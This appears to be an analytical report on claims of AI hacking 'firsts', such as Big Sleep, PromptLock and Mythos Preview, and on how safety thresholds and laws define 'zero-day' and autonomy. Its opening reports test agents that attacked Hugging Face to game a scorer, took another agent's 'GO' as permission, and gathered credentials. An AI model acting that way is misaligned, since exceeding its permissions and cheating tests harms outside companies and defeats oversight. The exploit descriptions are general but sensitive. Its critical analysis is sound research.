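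The agents received orders from one another. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to the rest. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to give that permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In GTG-1002's campaign, an operator would have given that approval.

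| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | People wanted intelligence | People wanted to measure how well the models could hack |
| Choice of victim | Operators | Agents |
| Carrying out the steps | Mostly Claude | Agents |
| Permission to escalate | Operators | No person; sometimes other agents |
| Checking the results | Operators, probably with automatic tests | Agents |

Both attacks might score 90 percent or more for autonomy if the measure is the share of logged actions the AI performed. If the measure is the share of decisions to escalate that the AI made, GTG-1002 would score close to zero and the Hugging Face attack would score 100 percent.

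People at OpenAI still made decisions that affected what happened. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced suspicious activity to an *ExploitGym* run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a related outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on the 7th. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI may deserve blame for some of these decisions, but allowing a test to continue is different from ordering an attack on another company.

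How far the agents chose their own aim is less clear. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had gone to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal", which people had given them. OpenAI believed at the time that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test.

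The agents therefore chose a victim and a crime that nobody had suggested to them, although they did not invent their final goal. GTG-1002's operators had kept both choices for themselves. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which was even further from anything a person had asked for.

The evidence for all this is better than the evidence about GTG-1002, though it is not complete. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

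## What was new in results called "novel" or "first"?

Most AI hacking results that companies have announced as a "first" were new in a narrower way than the announcements suggested. They usually involved a new instance of a familiar class of flaw, with a language model doing work that a person or an older tool used to do. Some claims are true only because their wording excludes earlier results. One widely publicized piece of supposedly criminal software turned out to come from a university laboratory.

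### One claim with seven conditions

In November 2024, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a free database engine that many other programs contain. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, had built the agent with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a "previously unknown exploitable memory-safety issue", and limited the claim to "widely used real-world software". A memory-safety issue is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not access.

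| Words in the claim | Earlier results they exclude |
|---|---|
| Public | Any flaws that companies or spy agencies had found with AI and kept secret |
| AI agent | The thousands of flaws that fuzzers had found |
| Previously unknown | The published flaws that GPT-4 exploited in the Illinois tests |
| Exploitable | Bugs that only crash a program, on a strict reading |
| Memory-safety | Flaws in the logic of websites, which other AI tools were already reporting |
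| Widely used | The unlisted XSS flaw that an Illinois agent came across in flusity-CMS, if it was unreported |
| Real-world | The programs that DARPA's organisers wrote for the Cyber Grand Challenge |

Several of these conditions are reasonable. Without "AI agent", Google's claim to be first would fail, because fuzzers had found such flaws many years earlier. "Previously unknown" and "real-world" describe what made the result interesting. "Memory-safety" is more convenient for Google, since it excludes a whole field in which Google had competitors. "Exploitable" matters most, because it distinguishes Big Sleep's flaw from one that Google itself credited to somebody else.

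Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws, found that earlier bug. A certain input made SQLite follow an empty memory address, which normally crashes a program. Google said the finding inspired it to test Big Sleep on SQLite and look for "a more serious vulnerability".

Team Atlanta's bug was also public, previously unknown and in the same program, apparently in a version that people were already running. Most classifications count it as a memory error. Google's claim to be first therefore depends mainly on whether a crash is "exploitable", a word Google did not define. CVSS, the standard scale for rating vulnerabilities, counts making a system unavailable as a harm, along with stealing or altering data. Carlini and colleagues later ranked a crash with a similar cause as the most critical flaw Mythos Preview had found in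 OpenBSD. But many researchers use "exploitable" only for flaws that let an attacker take control, and by that definition Google's claim is defensible.

The flaw Big Sleep found in SQLite could, in principle, do more than crash the program. SQLite numbers a table's columns and uses −1 for a hidden column that identifies each row. One function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a list. For the hidden column that position is −2, so the function writes to memory before the start of the list. In Google's tests, this damaged an address that the program was about to follow. The detailed part of Google's post describes the flaw only as "likely exploitable" and gives a one-line query that crashes the program, but no exploit. The function belongs to an extension that is on by default in SQLite's command-line program but not in the library that other software uses.

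The phrase "widely used" describes SQLite, but hardly anyone used the version with the flaw. Google reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The early fix protected users, but it also means that Big Sleep caught a recent mistake rather than one that had survived years of use.

### What Big Sleep started from

Google's team had narrowed the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's source code and removing the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the altered lines and the developer's note, and asked it to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. Security researchers call this variant analysis. The team thought it suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because the agent could start from a concrete theory.

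In the successful run, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent's theory was wrong. It suspected two functions affected by the change and tried to adapt the developers' own test, but the test failed because it needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent searched for a substitute and chose an extension that generates lists of numbers, which led it to a different bug in another function. It explained the cause precisely only after the program had crashed. The Big Sleep team pointed out that human researchers often find flaws this way.

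The crash came from a check that the developers had written into the code. The team gave the agent a test build in which this check stops SQLite as soon as the position in the list is out of range. Ordinary releases leave out such checks, so the agent would have had a harder time noticing the mistake in one of those.

The team also looked into why fuzzers had missed the flaw. One standard setup left out the extension, and another contained an older copy of the function without the bug. The team then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for 150 processor-hours and did not find the flaw, even though the sample inputs contained the necessary keywords. They acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to database queries, since most random changes make a query invalid, and thought "a target-specific fuzzer would be at least as effective" as their agent. By the team's account, Big Sleep was a first for AI agents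 but not an advance over the best conventional tools.

Later that month, Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) made a weaker claim. It presented 26 new vulnerabilities and called one of them, in the encryption library OpenSSL, "one of the first" in critical software to be discovered by language models. The models wrote or improved fuzz targets, which are small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to a chosen piece of code, and a fuzzer then produced the crashes. "One of the first" avoids a dispute over who was first, but "discovered by LLMs" is generous to the models. The post also says "found with AI", which fits the division of labour better.

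### The "world's first" of October 2024

The security company Protect AI had claimed a first shortly before Google did. Its free tool Vulnhuntr uses Claude to search Python programs, according to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024). The tool's description, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, contains the phrase "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities".

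Vulnhuntr traces data from input that a remote user controls, through every function that handles it, to the server's output. Claude reads the code along this path, explains any suspected flaw, proposes an attack and rates its confidence. Asokan (2024) reported in *Researchers Debut AI Tool That Helps Detect Zero-Days* that the results were still inconsistent, though the developers said the tool raised fewer false alarms.

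This claim has far fewer conditions than Google's, so it is easier to challenge. If "0day" means a flaw unknown to the model, the Illinois group's agents had exploited such flaws by June 2024. If it means a flaw unknown to the software's maker, Team Atlanta's SQLite bug is an obvious competitor. Another appeared within days, when Karger (2024) wrote in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* that his company ZeroPath had been finding critical vulnerabilities with AI agents since July, and credited researchers in DARPA's contest with the earliest practical work. Companies may not publish such claims in the order they found the flaws.

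In an October 2024 press article that CISO2CISO reposted, Kang, who had led the Illinois work, noted that Vulnhuntr does not carry out attacks. He also said it was hard to judge without an analysis of false positives or a comparison with existing tools such as ZAP and Burp Suite. This was a fair criticism, and Rohlf had made nearly the same one of Kang's own group in February. Kang also defended his paper on teams of agents in the article, saying the correct description was that the group "simulate the zero-day setting", which is more accurate than the paper's title.

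### The attack that Big Sleep is said to have stopped

In July 2025, Google claimed another first for Big Sleep. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the company believed this was the first use of an AI agent "to directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild". According to Joyce, Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, that was "known only to threat actors" and that attackers were about to use. A query could contain more sums, counts and similar calculations than SQLite had columns for, which corrupted the program's memory.

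If Joyce's description is accurate, this flaw was an unusually clear zero-day in the sense most practitioners share, since attackers knew of it and the product's makers did not. The Illinois flaws were almost the reverse, because they had been publicly described but the model could not read the descriptions. Google's annual count would still exclude the flaw Joyce described, because it covers only exploited zero-days.

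The evidence that Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, foiled an attack is thin. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to provide technical details. It was unclear what Google's analysts had told Big Sleep and how they knew that an attack was coming. SecurityWeek found no reports of attackers exploiting SQLite flaws, and the US government's incomplete list of exploited vulnerabilities contained none. This absence is not evidence for or against Google's claim, because there would be no victims whether Big Sleep foiled an attack or nobody was planning one.

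Joyce wrote that a human in Big Sleep's place would have had to go through two versions of the source code to see where the vulnerability was. If the analysts already knew which two versions to compare, the agent had to find a dangerous change among the differences, which is closer to the seeded search of 2024 than to an open one. That would still be useful if time was short. Joyce attributed the success to speed and accuracy but did not say how long the search took.

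The word "directly" also gives the agent a large share of the credit. Analysts supplied the warning, Big Sleep located the flaw, and SQLite's developers wrote the patch and released it in late June. Google may have had good reasons to hide how it learned of the attackers' plans, but while it does so, outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed but not that anyone was about to use it.

### Ransomware without criminals

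On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. PromptLock sends fixed, built-in prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download. The model generates short scripts, which PromptLock runs to list files, inspect them, copy some and encrypt others. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* explained that the program behaves slightly differently each time, which makes it harder for defensive software to recognise. The article's subheading credited "hackers" with finally finding a practical use for such models.

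The hackers were researchers at New York University. They had written the program for a study called "Ransomware 3.0", which tested whether language models could carry out a whole ransomware attack for someone who cannot program. A university spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that a sample had ended up on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, where ESET came across it (*AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*). Two days after its announcement, ESET learned that the program was NYU's, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The program does not work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

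ESET was fairly careful in its announcement, saying that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But the headline of its press release dropped the word "known", and the later Tom's Hardware article wrongly reported that ESET had claimed to find the program in the wild.

On 3 September, ESET added a note about the university study but kept its claim that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". The claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but not if it means software that criminals use for extortion, which PromptLock was not. Under either definition, the university deserves credit for the new idea, since ESET's contribution was to find the file. "Zero-day" can be ambiguous in a similar way, because one writer may mean an exploit and another an attack.

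ESET also wrote that PromptLock "autonomously determines" whether to copy or encrypt files, based on predefined prompts. The model does make that choice, but the researchers had already set the options.

### The exploit with an invented score

By May 2026, Google had a stronger case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that Google believed was "developed with AI", the first such exploit it had identified. The exploit was a Python script for attacking a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems, which Google did not name.

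The script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, such as a code from a phone. The tool was supposed to require this check, but its developer had written a fixed exception into the code, based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. Attackers still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw is less serious than one that lets anybody in, though two-factor authentication exists largely to stop people who have stolen a password.

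The exploit fits the older meanings of "zero-day" much better than most of the disputed results. The software's maker did not know about the flaw until Google reported it, and somebody had written working code to exploit it, which satisfies even the original sense that Fortra's author defends. It is less clear whether anyone used the exploit. Google described an actor "using" it, but also wrote that the group had planned a mass attack and that Google's discovery "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the implementation had probably interfered with its use.

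Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to discover the flaw and to turn it into an exploit, because of the script's structure and content. The code contained long tutorial-style explanations, detailed help menus and very tidy formatting. It also included a CVSS severity score that the model had apparently made up, since an unpublished flaw has no official score and a criminal has little reason to invent one for a script he plans to use.

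These signs are good evidence that a model wrote at least some of the script. They are much weaker evidence about who found the flaw:

| Who found the flaw? | Who wrote the exploit? | Would the script look like this? | "Developed with AI"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A model | Yes | Yes |
| A person | A model | Yes | Yes |
| A person | A person, who had a model tidy and explain the code | Probably | Yes, loosely |
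| A person | A person | Unlikely | No |

Let *M* mean that a model found the flaw, *H* that a person did, and *S* that the script has these features. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives

P(*M* | *S*) / P(*H* | *S*) = [P(*M*) / P(*H*)] × [P(*S* | *M*) / P(*S* | *H*)].

If a model wrote the exploit, the script's style is about equally likely whether or not a model also found the flaw, so it hardly changes the odds that one did.

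Google also argued that fuzzers look for crashes, which misplaced trust does not cause, while a language model can read the code, infer what the developer wanted and notice an exception that contradicts it. This makes an AI discovery plausible, but human reviewers also find such mistakes by reading code. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a blog post by a security veteran, calls Google's framing "technically correct". It also credits the model with work that used to need a competent human auditor, which is more than the published evidence supports.

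A record of the criminals' exchanges with the model would settle the matter. Anthropic could examine what the operators typed in GTG-1002's campaign because they were using Claude. Google did not believe that these criminals had used Gemini, so any such record is with another company or on the criminals' own computers.

Google's "first" also means only the first case that Google caught. In IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, calls it "the first tangible evidence that we can see", and the security expert Adrian Sanabria doubts that it was the first. An attacker who deleted the comments and the invented score would have removed most of the signs Google described. Other attackers deliberately leave model-written text in their code. The Russia-linked malware LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight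 saving time 32 times, apparently to look harmless. Style will therefore become a less reliable way to tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit.

Some coverage claimed a bigger first than Google did. Everykey's *Google Caught the First AI-Generated Zero-Day. Now What?*, a newsletter from a security vendor, describes the exploit as "engineered autonomously". Google had said that a model supported the work, so a person could have been involved at every step.

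### Old techniques, new flaws

Beaumont objected to Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 partly because the attackers' techniques were familiar. Intezer's *What the Anthropic report on AI espionage means for security leaders* also says the attackers "didn't invent a new weapon", but it argues that they had found a far more effective way to use existing ones.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the company's Mythos Preview model relied on "well understood exploitation techniques". They said the particular flaws and the way the model combined the techniques were new. They added that most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities do not develop new techniques either.

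If novelty required a new technique or a new class of flaw, few of the results above would qualify:

| Result | New instance? | New class or technique? | What was new about the AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Yes | No | An agent found a memory error in SQLite |
| Big Sleep, 2025 | Yes | No sign of either | An agent found a flaw before an expected attack |
| PromptLock | No flaw involved | A new way to generate ransomware scripts, perhaps | A model wrote them during the attack |
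| Criminals' exploit, 2026 | Yes | No | A model helped somebody write it |
| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD | Yes | No, by Anthropic's account | Nobody helped after the first request |
| GTG-1002 | None reported | No | Claude carried out most of the steps |

It is harder to decide whether a new combination amounts to a new technique. One of Anthropic's Linux exploits used flaws that were already public and patched. A mistake in the part of Linux that schedules network traffic left a deleted entry on a list. Mythos Preview filled the entry's old memory with the address of a block of data it had prepared. The scheduler treated this block as a queue and called a function to check whether a packet was waiting. The exploit had replaced that function with the one that installs a program's access rights, which treated the same block as a record of rights. The block was a copy of the system's record for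 its all-powerful user, with two words changed so that it would also work as a queue.

Refilling deleted memory and redirecting a function call are standard methods, but using one block in two roles is ingenious. Carlini and colleagues do not claim that nobody had done it before, and they thought it conceivable but unlikely that the model had drawn on prior knowledge of these flaws. Someone would have to compare the method with published exploits to establish that it was new. The model may have built a fairly original attack from unoriginal flaws, whereas the criminals' exploit of May 2026 used an unknown flaw in an apparently simple way.

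### A flaw from 2007

The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found on its own, CVE-2026-4747, resembles one that had been public for more than 18 years. Both were in code that checks messages under RPCSEC_GSS, a security protocol for calling functions on another computer. The entries by MITRE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) and FreeBSD, together with the details in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), allow a comparison:

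| | CVE-2007-3999 | CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | MIT Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network | FreeBSD |
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Mistake | A long string in a message overflows a buffer on the stack | The function copies part of a message into a stack buffer without checking that it fits |
| Public since | September 2007 | March 2026 |

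The two functions have nearly the same name and purpose, and they contain the same class of mistake. Since the FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old in 2026, it probably entered the code after the Kerberos flaw was public. The records do not show whether Mythos Preview had information about the older flaw. They also do not show whether the two functions share code, and finding out would require comparing the functions' histories.

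The model may well have learned about the 2007 flaw in training, since there had been plenty of time for it to enter the data. Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". They also argue that training data cannot contain a zero-day, which is true of the flaw itself, but the data can contain closely related flaws. Google had set up Big Sleep to take one bug and look for another like it. If the model recognised the pattern, it did something similar by itself.

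CVE-2026-4747 was still a zero-day, because FreeBSD's developers did not know about it. It closely resembled a published flaw, yet nobody had reported it for 17 years, which supports Anthropic's argument about scale. Carlini and colleagues suggest that it is practical for models to search files that people skip on the assumption that someone has already checked them.

There has also been a dispute over who exploited the flaw first. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* accuses Anthropic of hiding that others had already built an exploit with Opus 4.6. The accusation is wrong, because Anthropic's technical post mentions that exploit. Anthropic says Mythos Preview wrote its own exploit during the search that found the flaw. That would be before Anthropic reported the flaw on 19 March, and at least ten days before Calif had an exploit. The disclosure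 record only partly confirms this. It dates a hash of the finding to 20 March, but the published data behind the hash include a time stamp from 14 May, so the hash alone cannot show what Anthropic had in March.

### When the price is what changed

The best remaining argument for calling these results new is that AI has changed the cost, speed or scale of hacking. Anthropic's Firefox benchmark isolates such a change quite well because it tested two models on the same flaws. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Both attacked a simplified test version of the browser without its outer defences. Mythos Preview often succeeded at an attack that had almost always failed before, although the flaws, and presumably the techniques, were not new.

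Lower costs matter because some defences only make an attack tedious. In the FreeBSD attack, Mythos Preview needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but had room for only 200, so it split them across six messages and used the first five to write data into memory. An expert could have done this too, but might have found it too tedious or been too expensive to hire. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rely on tedium to become considerably weaker.

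A lower price for exploits can create new victims even without a new technique. Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals expect to earn $6,000 from attacking an obscure program. An expert who needs three weeks to write the exploit and charges $4,000 a week would cost them $12,000, so they leave the program alone. Mythos Preview's Linux exploit with the double-purpose block cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. More than half of the attempts in that test succeeded, so even if every failure cost as much as this success, the price per working exploit would be below $4,000. At that price, the criminals would make at least $2,000.

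Critics reply that attackers have been automating their work for decades. Josh More, a security consultant at IANS, distinguishes a new flaw in a known class from "a truly novel type of attack". He points out that attackers already used software to turn patches into exploits, and he sees AI as speeding up this trend. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes a critic who agrees that AI probably lowers labour costs but denies that it changes the rules.

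Speed and scale are not new in themselves. The Slammer worm spread within minutes, and Google's fuzzing project had found more than 11,000 vulnerabilities by late 2024. But Slammer could use only one flaw, and fuzzers mostly find mistakes that cause a crash. Models add speed to tasks that used to require judgement, such as working out what a developer intended. Unmitigated Risk, which also regards automated attacks as old, calls this "broad delegated judgment at machine speed".

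The judgement need not be very good. Google reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. According to the blogger, if each attempt is cheap enough, such a group can discard the bad answers and keep the few that work, which is how fuzzing has always worked.

Joyce applied a much stricter test in July 2025, when she wrote that AI had not yet caused a major incident by doing something "that humans simply couldn't have done". That test is sensible for identifying a break with the past, but it measures danger poorly because criminals do most of their damage with methods that people can use. More argues that how somebody found a vulnerability hardly matters to a defender compared with how exploitable and common it is and how quickly one can deal with it, so he would drop the question of novelty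 altogether.

A claim about cost or scale still needs a comparison. Expert testers told Anthropic that some of Mythos Preview's exploits would have taken them weeks, but this was an estimate, and nobody timed them on the same task. The program curl offers a better comparison. For years, its developers had run conventional code analysers and fuzzers on it and used the strictest compiler settings. Daniel Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI then led to between two and three hundred more bug fixes, before anyone had tried Mythos Preview on the code. Most of these bugs may have been harmless, but the older tools had missed them.

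## What do safety thresholds and laws mean by these words?

OpenAI has a rule for when a model's hacking ability is too dangerous to develop under ordinary precautions. The rule uses the words "zero-day" and "novel", as well as "without human intervention", which means "autonomous". How these words are interpreted can therefore determine whether work on a model has to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level and used "zero-day" in its ordinary sense. OpenAI's evidence was less clear on "many" and "hardened", two words that had caused no dispute. California and the European Union have written laws that do not rely on the term "zero-day".

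### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified standards strict enough for that level. The framework aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

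A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools and "without human intervention", it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A hardened system has extra defences that make its flaws difficult to exploit.

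OpenAI states these conditions without defining their terms, which leaves a lot of room:

| Words | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero-day" | The prompt does not describe the flaw, or the flaw is newer than the training data | The software's maker does not know of the flaw |
| "Functional" exploits | They work on a test build | They work on the released product with all its defences on |
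| "Many hardened" systems | A few well-protected products | Most kinds of important software, in their best-protected form |
| "Without human intervention" | Nobody directs the individual steps | Nobody steps in between the first request and the finished exploit |
| "Novel strategies" | Known methods in a new combination, or applied to a new flaw | A method that nobody has used before |

A model could meet the loosest reading of the exploit condition by attacking published flaws in a few well-protected products, as long as nobody described the flaws to it. The strictest reading would require it to find unpublished flaws in browsers, operating systems, phones and industrial controllers, and turn them into working attacks without further human input.

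The loose reading of "zero-day" is plausible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used *CVE-Bench*, whose "zero-day setting" uses published flaws, to assess models for the High level. It retired the benchmark because newer models had nearly reached the maximum score.

"Novel" may add very little to "zero-day". OpenAI gives "novel zero-days" as an example when explaining why novel operations are dangerous, so a new flaw of a familiar kind might count as novel. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with AI laws, repeats the Critical wording for the highest of its three tiers. But it also gives "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws as an example of the middle tier, so novelty alone does not separate the two. The examples for the highest tier include "unknown vulnerabilities", but OpenAI, like NIST in its glossary, does not specify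 who must be unaware of them.

"Zero-day" does not clearly separate High from Critical either. The *Preparedness Framework* defines High using only the phrase "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which could include public ones. But in a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said a High model might develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". That is close to the Critical definition, which differs in specifying "many" systems, "all severity levels" and "without human intervention".

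The Critical wording hardly changed before OpenAI applied it. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, quotes the same two conditions and omits only the detail that the model may use tools. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future work. Two weeks later, the company designated Astra as Critical without mentioning a new version.

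### The evidence about Astra

OpenAI did not state which of the two conditions Astra had met. Its summary in *Path to Astra* resembles the exploit condition, stating that with the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems. In the system card two days later, OpenAI instead wrote "new ways to exploit them". OpenAI is withholding how the exploits work while the products may still be vulnerable, so outsiders cannot check whether the techniques were new or only the flaws were.

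The tests differed in how much they could show about zero-days:

| Test | Were the flaws unknown to the makers? | What people supplied | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No, all 41 were public | Source code, a description and the patch | Full score |
| OpenAI's newer set for ExploitBench | No, but they became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff | Presumably the same | Far more complete exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, plus two unknown flaws |
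| Sandbox Bench | Yes, for all but one | Source code and isolated targets | 10 of 22 targets, against one for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Expert-led tests | Yes | A goal, source code, builds and standard tools | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system |
| Tests by the security company Irregular | For some of the successful attacks | Isolated test environments | 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

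ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra's perfect score is therefore not evidence about zero-days, and OpenAI suspected that training data had inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that to attack the engine.

OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The Illinois researchers would have called these zero-days, but OpenAI reserves the term for two other flaws that Astra discovered and used during the test. The company was reporting those two to the software's maintainers.

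The expert-led tests come closest to the wording of the Critical level. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a task. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules forbade them to offer expert knowledge or ideas or to steer the research. Web access is less of a problem here than in the Illinois experiment of April 2024, because nobody had published anything about these flaws.

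In the browser test, Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours that escaped the browser's sandbox and could run commands on the computer. The experts then realised that the test build lacked some of the official release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours.

Whether that second request was "human intervention" depends on how the term is read. Anthropic's definition of "fully autonomously" excludes human involvement after the first request, so the attack on the official release does not qualify. The experts also noticed a problem that Astra had apparently missed or ignored. But OpenAI reports no technical advice from them, and the second request might have been unnecessary if the first had named the official release.

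The operating-system test is clearer evidence that Astra worked alone, because OpenAI mentions no second request. Within 12 hours, Astra had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's two accounts differ on how the exploit worked. *Path to Astra* says Astra combined several flaws, while the system card says it found several but used only one in the finished attack. This difference does not affect whether Astra worked alone, but it leaves unclear how complicated the attack was.

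OpenAI's summary paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is a much lower standard. GTG-1002's operators did not guide each step, but they approved the main escalations. A model that needed such approvals would meet the paraphrased standard but not the framework's. The summary also understates how strict OpenAI's own tests were, since the experts were not allowed to steer Astra at all.

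It is harder to judge whether two products, together with the results of the other tests, amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's results support "many" better than "hardened". Astra solved 38 percent of the challenges in the main test of real software and hardware, up from 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

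OpenAI also describes its browser and operating-system targets as "hardened", so the two companies may have meant different things by the word. They may also have given Astra different amounts of time or help. OpenAI has kept the products in its expert-led tests secret, which prevents a comparison.

The framework lets OpenAI resolve such conflicts through "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, since better prompts or software might get more out of it, so Astra's successes counted for more than its failures. That is sensible for deciding whether to take precautions, but "Critical" describes the model less exactly than its definition suggests.

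A second model has since received the same rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI counted the unknown flaws separately, so readers can exclude the 360 known ones. But the word "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work people did.

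### Thresholds that avoid the disputed words

A developer could define a threshold by tasks instead. ExploitBench breaks an attack into 16 achievements that a program can check, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own instructions. ExploitGym has a single goal. In the version OpenAI used, a model had to run code on the target and retrieve a secret, and an AI judge had to confirm that the model had exploited the intended flaw. A threshold such as "succeeds on half of these flaws" would not depend on what "novel" or "zero-day" means. But such tests quickly become too easy for models. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

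Thresholds could also be defined by human working time. The UK AI Security Institute used this unit to measure how well Astra does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. According to the system card, this was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A cyber threshold could cover attacks that would take an expert a week. But someone would have to time experts, and nobody knows in advance how long a person would need to find an unknown flaw.

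The simplest alternative is to compare a new model with an old one. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring when models "of Sol capability or higher" use tools during testing or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). GPT-5.6 Sol was only at the High level, so this precaution applies before anyone has decided whether a model is Critical. Outsiders can learn very little from it about what the model can do.

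OpenAI has tied other precautions to the stage of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before its release. The reviewers still have to judge how dangerous the model is, but the reviews take place whether or not it has produced a zero-day exploit.

### Human oversight and real attacks in law

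California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

The crucial word is "meaningful". The approvals by GTG-1002's operators look like meaningful supervision, but in Anthropic's examples they took only a few minutes, so a lawyer could argue either side. The attack on Hugging Face more clearly lacked meaningful supervision because no person directed it. Neither attack is known to have caused harm on the scale the law requires.

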